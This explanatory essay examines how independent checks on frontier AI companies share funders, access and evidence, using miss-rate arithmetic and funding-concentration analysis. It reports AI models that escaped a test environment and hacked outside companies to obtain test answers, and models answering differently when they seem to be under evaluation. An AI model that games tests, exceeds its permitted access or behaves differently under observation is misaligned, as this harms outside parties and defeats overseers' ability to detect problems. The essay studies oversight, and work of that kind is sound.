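# Layered accountability for AI safety when the checks depend on the AI industry

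## Who checks AI companies and when the checks become circular

Layered accountability is the practice of having several bodies check the same organisation, so that one may catch what another misses. In a listed company, for example, an internal audit team, an outside auditor, the board and a regulator all look at the same accounts. In AI safety, the organisations being checked are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general AI models. A *check* is any person, body or procedure meant to find out whether such a company's safety claims are true, and each check is one layer.

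Many of these checks depend on access and information that the companies themselves supply. A company decides whether to admit an evaluator, provides the login, writes the document under review, and sometimes has a say in what the evaluator can publish. Several checks can therefore fail at once for the same reason, in which case five checks provide little more assurance than one.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a recent example of how layered accountability looks on paper. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent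 external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. The public may want more than that. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted from September 17 to 20, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

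### The layers

Internal evaluations are tests that a company runs on its own models. A company may use these and other records to write a risk report, which argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic published one in August 2026, covering misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The board of directors sits above the staff who do this work and can in principle overrule the executives. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official, recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

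Outside evaluators are separate organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. The nonprofit METR is among the most prominent. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part. Watchdogs rate or criticise companies, rely largely on donations and usually have no access to a company's internal systems. One of them is SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Its director, Henry Papadatos, told Curi that the companies' voluntary disclosures were welcome but rested "only" on "their goodwill".

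Frontier AI companies also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on how outside assessments should work. Governments run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify the final safeguards and that OpenAI had no duty to act on its findings.

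Courts can force a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, but only once somebody sues, which mostly happens after the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, alleging among other things that the company had cut short safety testing of its GPT-4o model. The press can move sooner if insiders talk. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

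### What a check needs

Each of these layers needs money, access, evidence, people, methods and authority, in differing amounts. A *dependency* is anything a check needs but does not control.

An independent safety group's income can fall sharply from one year to the next. Redwood Research, an independent laboratory that works on AI safety methods, took in $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Large grants often arrive in one year and pay for several, so Redwood's funding was probably steadier than these figures suggest. But its assets also fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years.

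Access is the ability to examine a model, a system or the staff who run it. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers often have to share a single connection to an unreleased model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Evidence is the material a checker reasons from: test results, logs, incident records and internal documents. Checkers have one without the other more often than one might expect. For example, a tester can query a model all week without learning what it did on the company's own network last month.

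In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. This is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's own security team had spotted suspicious activity. It seems right for the Anthropic case, because the evidence was in records that only Anthropic could check.

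People who can audit AI companies are scarce. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because the work of any unmatched role goes unaudited. He also thinks auditors need to talk with staff more than they need documents, since a million documents would leave them as helpless as none.

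Even a well-funded, well-staffed evaluator can fail if it lacks adequate methods. Krywko describes how researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are relevant to any test that a model can recognise as a test.

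Finally, authority is the power to demand an answer and make the company act on it. Most layers lack this power. Apollo Research (2026), another outside evaluator, notes that companies voluntarily give access to models before release.

### Circular checks and common dependencies

A check is *circular* when it needs something that the checked company supplies, whether directly or through another check.

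In the direct case, the company supplies the check itself or something the check can't run without. The testers depend on a shared connection that the company issues, caps and can switch off. Six METR employees are in a similar position but work much closer to the company. Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace in October 2026 but kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

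The indirect case, in which one check relies on another that the company supplies, is easier to overlook. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on the company's internal version of its August risk report. Reviewers in this position can catch a bad inference or a contradiction, but they are unlikely to catch an incident that the company left out. The same is true of a journalist who writes about the review or a director who reads both the review and the article. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on similar material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions about a previous risk report.

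Checks can also fail together even when the AI company does nothing to cause it. A *common dependency* is something that two or more checks rely on, so its failure can disable them all. Suppose two evaluators depend on grants from the same foundation. If the foundation loses interest in AI, both stop testing in the same year. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations that companies had cited in 75 system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The companies had run 68% of these themselves, and funding for the outside evaluations came disproportionately from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Using the same test or recruiting from the same small pool of people can create the same kind of weakness.

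A dependency can be both circular and common, and fixing one fault can leave the other in place. For example, all testers might reach a company's model through one connection that the company controls. If each tester gets a separate connection, they no longer all rely on the same one, but the company can still cut off their access. If a neutral body hosts the model for all testers, the company can no longer cut off access, but every tester now depends on the host.

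### Dependence is not bias

Dependence concerns what a check needs and who can take it away, whereas bias is a slant in the check's conclusions. An evaluator may rely on a company for access, data and office space and still report honestly and reach the right answer.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the risks of automated research, drew on non-public material that Anthropic had provided. METR (2026) still found the company's evidence too weak to establish its conclusion, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own evaluations of the model. Apollo Research had gone further in February 2026, declining to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its list of assessments, *Scheming research*.

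Even so, a reader cannot tell from a verdict whether the evaluator was honest. If the risk from a model really is low, a candid evaluator will say so, and so will a timid one who would have said the same had the risk been high. METR's criticisms do count in its favour, but they came alongside agreement on the main point, in May and again in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks had been low while finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Neither review required METR to tell the public that catastrophe was likely at a company it relied on for access, which is when that dependence would matter.

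Readers could judge an assessment better if they saw the evidence behind it, but often they cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust them on much of how the evidence supports those conclusions.

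### Why some dependence stays, and how layers get overcounted

The models, the logs and most of the people who understand them are inside the companies. Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed independent verifiers, accept that most of the expertise is inside the companies today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people are skilled at testing models and also have deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Companies and safety officials responded to complaints about evaluators' ties to the companies by telling Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

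Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The Forum therefore advises members to give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Security is a real concern. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses.

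Evaluators must therefore get much of their information from the company and guard it well. These needs do not by themselves justify letting the company choose the evaluator, decide when access ends or have the final say on redactions, since a third party could in principle do each of those. The companies' own case for outside testing also supports limiting their control. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), values such testing partly as protection against blind spots, but an evaluator who relies on the company's tests and documents is likely to share those blind spots.

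At a Stanford workshop in 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Critics now say much the same of arrangements that include outsiders. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, has about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. The essay is a polemic, and Gyges admits to having no proof for a suspicion about one of METR's grants, but the point about revocable access doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

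Under the White House accord, employees run the controls, and other employees of the same company check them. The company gives the outside evaluator access, and the board committee reads reports from all three. If the people who run the controls fail to record an incident, the other three layers may well miss it, so the four layers amount to fewer than four independent checks.

Counting only one check would also be a mistake. The Forum distinguishes assessments that review the developer's own work from those in which outsiders apply their own methods. Outsiders who use their own methods still need the company's permission to test, but they may find something that the company's tests could never have found. How much more a stack of checks is worth than a single check is partly a matter of arithmetic, so anyone judging a stack should start by calculating what each check adds when the others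 may fail alongside it. That calculation is only as good as the knowledge of what the checks share, so the next step is to trace what every check needs, who supplies it and who can withdraw it. If the tracing shows that a check is circular, it can be redesigned by changing who pays, who appoints or who can compel. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's published reviews of it form a real stack to which this method can be applied.

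## Calculating how much each extra check adds

Suppose that an AI model has a serious problem that its developer has not noticed, and that three checks look for it. The chance that a check fails to find such a problem is its miss rate. In an invented example, the company's internal evaluation has a miss rate of 0.2, an outside evaluator 0.3 and a watchdog 0.4, and an alarm from any one of them is enough to bring the problem to light. If the checks fail independently, so that one check's failure gives no hint about whether the others will fail, the chance that all three miss is the product of their miss rates:

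0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024

The internal evaluation, the best of the three checks, would miss one problem in five by itself. Together, the three would miss about one in 42.

### Adding a common cause

Independence is a strong assumption when all three checks rely on records that the company keeps. Records can be incomplete without any bad intent. Suppose that in one case in ten the records lack evidence of the problem, so all three checks miss it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let c be its probability, here 0.10.

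For a fair comparison, each check should be as good overall as it was before. The internal evaluation still misses 20% of problems, but half of those misses now come from the common cause. Write m for a check's overall miss rate and r for its residual miss rate, which is the chance that it misses when the common cause is absent. Then m = c + (1 − c) × r, and so:

r = (m − c) / (1 − c)

The residual miss rates are 0.111, 0.222 and 0.333. All three checks miss if the common cause occurs, or if it does not occur and each of them fails for its own reasons:

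joint miss = c + (1 − c) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.107

This is about four and a half times the figure for independent checks, although no single check has become worse. The common cause is responsible for 93% of the cases in which all three miss a problem, so better tests or more skilled staff could remove very little of the remaining risk unless they also made the common cause rarer.

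### What a fourth check is worth

The joint miss cannot fall below c, however many checks share the dependency, because they all fail whenever the common cause occurs. Suppose there is money for one of two candidates for a fourth check. The first has a miss rate of 0.15, better than any of the existing three, but relies on the same records. Adding it reduces the joint miss from 0.107 to 0.100. The second misses half of all problems but gets its evidence elsewhere, for instance from former employees, and its failures are independent of the others. Adding it instead reduces the joint miss to 0.107 × 0.5, or about 0.054. Even an independent check that caught only 7% of problems would reduce the joint miss slightly more than the first candidate.

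Changing an existing check can help as much as adding a new one. If the watchdog got its evidence from another source and still missed 40% of problems overall, the probability that all three checks miss a problem would fall to 0.049, with no fourth check added.

The strong candidate is sometimes better than the weak separate one. If the common cause occurred in only one case in a hundred (c = 0.01), the strong candidate would reduce the joint miss to 0.013 and the weak one would reduce it to 0.016. The two are about equally useful when c is 0.015, and the strong candidate is better below that, so choosing between them requires a rough estimate of c.

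### From miss rates to belief

A miss rate is the chance of a clean report when there is a problem. Readers of the reports usually want to know how likely a problem is when the reports are clean, which also depends on how likely a problem was before the checks.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden problem and that the checks never raise false alarms. All 900 sound models then receive three clean reports. If the checks fail independently, an average of 2.4 faulty models also receive three clean reports, so the chance that a model with three clean reports is faulty is 2.4 out of 902.4, or about 0.3%. With the common cause, an average of 10.7 faulty models get through, and the chance is about 1.2%. After a clean report from the internal evaluation alone, the chance would be 2.2%.

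| Chance of the common cause (c) | Chance that all three checks miss a problem | Chance of a hidden problem after three clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.107 | 1.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.153 | 1.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 2.2% |

In the bottom row, every failure of the internal evaluation comes from the common cause, so the outside evaluator and the watchdog add nothing. In the other rows, they add something. Even at c = 0.10, three clean reports reduce the chance of a problem from 10% to 1.2%. But someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than four, which matters a great deal if the problem could cause a catastrophe.

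### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have done this kind of calculation for decades. A plant may have two pumps for the same job, but a fire or a bad maintenance procedure can stop both. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its duplicates. The c used above is beta multiplied by the miss rate. For the internal evaluation in the example, beta is one half.

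Even a small beta matters when the components are reliable, because shared causes then account for a larger share of the remaining risk. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in a thousand attempts to start it. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts. If 1% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about 11 times in a million.

Analysts of US plants now mostly use finer models, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives the proportion of failure events in which exactly two components fail together, exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also splits the events by cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the estimated proportion in which exactly two fail together is about 1.1% overall, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental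 causes, which include fire and extreme temperatures. A single figure for how dependent two components are can therefore hide large differences between causes. The same probably holds for AI evaluators, who might all rely on a company's documents but not on its funding.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Pumps are identical machines in the same building, so they sometimes fail together. Software engineers once hoped that people who work separately would do better, and developed a method called N-version programming. Separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. The expected gain in reliability depends on the same multiplication that gave 0.024.

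Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

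Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so the Irvine program would have been useless as a check on the Virginia one. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, so chance alone would probably not have produced even one shared failure. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any of the nine Virginia programs. In each of these pairs, the programmers had worked on different campuses under the same rules.

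Some of the shared faults were ordinary human mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that certain parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If some dangerous behaviours in AI models are harder to test for than others, evaluators who never speak to one another may well overlook the same ones.

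Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original paper was fairly cautious. The experiment covered one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults that others shared. Redundancy can still help. No test case defeated more than eight of the 27 programs, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all one million cases. But the experiment does refute the idea that working separately is enough to guarantee independent failures. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software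 that must almost never fail.

Cost used to be another obstacle, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Whether AI models make the same mistakes should be measured rather than assumed.

### Separate arguments for the same claim

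Reviews of AI companies are more like arguments than programs, because an evaluator assembles evidence, makes assumptions and concludes that a risk is low. Safety engineers sometimes require two separate arguments for the same claim, and call the combination a multi-legged argument. For example, the safety case for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain had two legs.

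Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much confidence a second leg might add. In their example, each leg would justify 90% confidence in a safety claim if its assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that those assumptions are false. If the claim is treated as false whenever the assumptions are, one leg gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, confidence. The gain from a second leg of the same quality depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false. If this happens 1% of the time, as it would if they were independent, confidence rises to 89.1%. At 5%, it rises to 85.5%. At 10%, the assumptions always fail together, so confidence stays at 81%.

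The same example shows why more evidence of one kind eventually stops helping. If there is a 10% chance that a company's tests do not resemble real use, confidence in the claim can be no higher than 90%, even if the company runs ten times as many tests and becomes almost certain of what they show. Adding a different kind of argument can raise confidence past this limit. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine an argument based on statistical testing, which gives 81% confidence by itself, with one based on mathematical proof, which gives 90%. If the two arguments' assumptions are independent, together they give 98.1%.

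They doubt that the assumptions are usually independent. If an engineer discovers that the tests did not represent real use, the engineer also has reason to suspect the specification behind the proof, since the team evidently understood the system less well than it thought. They cite physics as a cautionary example, where more than a century of peer review and repeated experiments did not prevent overconfidence about the accuracy of physical constants such as the speed of light.

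Even a completely favourable second leg can leave less confidence than the first leg alone. Littlewood and Wright (2007) found such cases using a more detailed model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, along with a plausible case in which a second leg reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. They take no position on whether favourable evidence lowers real experts' confidence in this way. It is easy to imagine this happening with AI, because a reader who learns that a thorough evaluator found nothing wrong at all may begin to wonder what the company showed the evaluator.

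### Juries that see the same evidence

The case for asking many people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows and eventually becomes almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and have no influence on one another can still make correlated errors, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods.

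In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) consider jurors who share one body of evidence and have no other information about the crime, though they may interpret the evidence differently. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, even an ideal interpreter of the evidence might convict. Dietrich and List proved that, as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

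For example, suppose that the evidence is misleading in one case in ten and that each juror has a 70% chance of interpreting it correctly. With 101 jurors, the majority will almost certainly interpret the evidence correctly, so it will reach the wrong verdict about one time in ten, and adding more jurors will not help. In the published version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2004) add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how strict that standard is.

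A jury decides by majority, whereas one alarm may be enough to reveal a problem in an AI model. The calculations therefore differ, but the same limit applies to both. Several evaluators who read one company's risk report resemble this jury, and their agreement is mostly evidence about what the report contains. Extra readers still help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) used more realistic assumptions about voters than Condorcet's and concluded that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

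### Where the calculation falls short

The main difficulty is that nobody knows c for AI companies. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a million test cases and a trusted answer to each. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI evaluators miss the same problem, and a problem that every check has missed won't appear in any record until something goes wrong.

Nuclear plants have far better data, but their estimates are still uncertain. The US database holds events going back to 1980. According to Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, two analysts review every event and outside experts make a final check, but deciding what counts as a common-cause failure still requires engineering judgement. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in the four years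 2017–2020, and they expect estimation to keep getting harder as failures become rarer.

It is therefore better to try a range of values for c than to defend one. In the example, someone who would accept at most a 0.5% chance of a hidden problem after three clean reports needs c to be below about 0.026. They then have to judge whether the company's records would lack the crucial evidence less than 2.6% of the time. This is still a judgement, but it is much more specific than judging whether the checks are independent, and people who know the company can debate it.

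The formula is also simplified in having a single common cause that disables every check completely. In a real stack, two evaluators might share a funder, two others might use the same test, and all of them might use the same login. The formula also leaves out false alarms, but these matter less. If each of the three checks wrongly raised an alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a problem after three clean reports would be 1.6% instead of 1.2%.

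Deliberate concealment is a more serious difficulty, because the calculation treats the common cause as an accident that is no more likely for a grave problem than for a minor one. A company may hide evidence because the problem is grave, and it may know which records each evaluator will ask for. Miss rates measured on problems that nobody was trying to hide would then greatly understate the chance of missing a hidden one. The jury literature has a similar case, in which a witness seems honest but is lying. When most jurors believe the witness, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict than a smaller one.

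Suppose the company in the example would conceal half of its serious problems from all three checks, and the earlier figures hold for the other half. The joint miss is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 0.55, and three clean reports reduce the chance of a hidden problem only from 10% to 5.8%. Adding any number of checks that relied on the same records would leave it at about 5.8%. Adding one check that missed half of all problems, but used evidence the company could not control, would reduce it to 3%.

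## Tracing funders and personal ties

Evaluation teams can share a dependency through a common funder or through personal ties. For instance, people on two teams that never exchange evidence may both hope to work for the company they are evaluating. Evaluators disclose many of these connections, but someone has to gather them from donor lists, tax returns, staff biographies and the back pages of long reports.

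### What to record

Tracing an evaluator's funders starts with listing its income over the past few years by source and amount. Free goods belong on the same list, priced at what the evaluator would otherwise pay for them.

Once the donors are known, the next step is to find out what each one owns. A foundation with half its wealth in the company under evaluation has far more to lose from that company's troubles than one with shares in thousands of companies. Tracing the money further is usually unnecessary, because almost any large fortune eventually leads back to the technology industry, and each further step weakens a donor's reason to care about a particular verdict. The exception is funds that pass on other people's money, where the search should continue to the people who put the money in.

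US private foundations must publish an annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which covers their investments. With the usual extension, the return for 2025 was not due until November 2026, and the value of a fast-growing company can multiply in that time. Ordinary charities, including most nonprofit evaluators, publish their total income but can leave donors' names out of the public copy, so readers depend on what each charity chooses to list.

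The rest of the record covers the staff who worked on the evaluation, the executives and board members who can overrule them, and their close families. It should list jobs and consulting work at the company or its rivals, talks about future jobs, and shares or options. Each entry needs a date so that a reader can tell someone who left a company six years ago from someone who left last spring.

### Measuring concentration

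Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares, a sum known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It works for donors too. Suppose an evaluator receives $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million from four donors:

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Dividing 1 by this figure gives the effective number of donors, which is how many equal donors would produce the same concentration. Here it is 3.3. Suppose the two largest donors are foundations funded by the same family's fortune. They then count as one donor with a 70% share, the index rises to 0.54, and the effective number falls to 1.9. If half of that fortune is shares in the company that the evaluator checks, then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of the evaluator's income depends on the company's share price.

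The funding overlap between two checks can be measured by taking the smaller of each funder's shares of their incomes and adding these up across funders. If one foundation supplies 60% of an evaluator's income and 50% of a watchdog's, and they have no other funder in common, the overlap is 50%. If the foundation left, each would lose at least half its income.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tests models on them, publishes enough about its funding for readers to calculate its effective number of donors. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. The listed amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022. A single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The page names nine donors, but the effective number is 1.1.

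The sum leaves out Epoch AI's contracts, for which the page gives no amounts. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI also invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that this will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group, and the portfolio is diversified, but it gives Epoch AI a small stake in the industry it measures. Before taking on a client, Epoch AI asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

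### The map of 519 evaluations

Epoch AI is a single, unusually open organisation. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers the whole field, matching each of its 519 evaluations to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Outside evaluators ran only about 166 of them (32%). The same evaluators appear across companies, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate.

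In any field with few funders, funding will look somewhat concentrated by chance. The study therefore compared the actual funding pattern with what chance alone would produce, and found it significantly more concentrated.

The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. The true concentration of funding could be higher or lower, depending on whether the undisclosed money comes from the same large foundations or from many small donors. Because the map starts from system cards, which companies write, it also omits any outside evaluation that a company chose not to cite. And a count of evaluations gives a quick test the same weight as a long investigation. The map is good evidence that outside evaluators share funders, but it doesn't show how much a particular evaluator would lose if one of those funders left.

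### METR's money

METR attracts more of this scrutiny than any other evaluator, partly because companies now expect more of it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. SE Gyges quotes a September 2026 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators who would verify companies' safety practices. An organisation in that role should expect questions about its funding that a research group would not face.

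METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier AI company employees. In an earlier fundraising post, however, METR was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding, so people whose pay and shares depended on the companies could have supplied almost half of its budget.

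METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. The UK's AI Security Institute also contributes, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

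METR's funding base appears much broader than Epoch AI's. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately moving away from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. But METR's list names donors without amounts, so outsiders cannot calculate its effective number of donors. The list is compatible with one donor having promised $50 million of the $71 million, which would make the number at most about two, or with ten donors having promised equal sums, which would make it ten. METR could show which is closer to the truth by publishing each large donor's share.

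The names reveal two dependencies that a reader might miss. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, so a cut in the British government's AI budget could weaken two checks at once. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, one of that fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board. It is unclear how much of METR's income this accounts for.

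METR discloses that it uses the companies' models for free in research and engineering as well as in evaluations. Evaluating a model requires running it, so some free use is part of the work. But METR would otherwise have to buy the tools it uses for engineering. It could probably afford to do so now, and an estimate of the free use's value would show how much money it saves METR.

### Coefficient Giving and the Anthropic stake

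Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. An employee of Redwood Research helped METR test OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's past grants to Redwood at about $25 million. It also quotes the founder of a safety start-up who was turned down for $1 million and said the field has "effectively one big funder".

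The newsletter is more reliable on who is connected to whom than on spending totals. It gives the same figure, $336 million, for this funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and for its spending on all causes since 2011.

Good Ventures reportedly owns a large stake in Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on X calling for a Congressional investigation, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) put the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and said it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. These figures come from an opponent and should count as an allegation until someone checks them against the foundation's tax return.

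Bass concludes from this stake that METR cannot afford to harm Anthropic and is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and the donors it names do not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. That list is incomplete, and money could reach METR through an intermediary, but Bass's post does not supply the evidence needed to show that Good Ventures overwhelmingly funds METR. The argument fits Epoch AI much better. If most of Good Ventures' wealth were in Anthropic shares, roughly half or more of Epoch AI's donations would depend on Anthropic's valuation, although that would still fall well short of showing that Epoch AI's benchmarks favour Claude.

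Bass also says that the organisations that fund METR fund the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. If so, some of the journalists who ought to catch an evaluator's mistakes have the same funders as the evaluator.

Good Ventures can give away more when Anthropic's value rises and less when it falls. On Bass's figures, a 1% fall would cost the foundation $77 million, more than Coefficient Giving's listed donations to Epoch AI since 2022. The usual reply, that the shares now belong to charity, is a good answer to the suspicion that Moskovitz is protecting a personal fortune, but it doesn't remove this dependence on Anthropic's value. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) predicted in November that people would give him this reply, which he thought missed the point.

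It is hard to say how strongly this affects anyone's behaviour. An evaluator who is lenient towards Anthropic gets only a tiny and uncertain share of any benefit to the foundation, and a foundation that wants to reduce the risks from AI should want to hear bad news. The foundation is more likely to influence which evaluators exist. A funder this large can do this without pressuring anyone, because groups whose approach it finds unconvincing may never get started. That would be a concern even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

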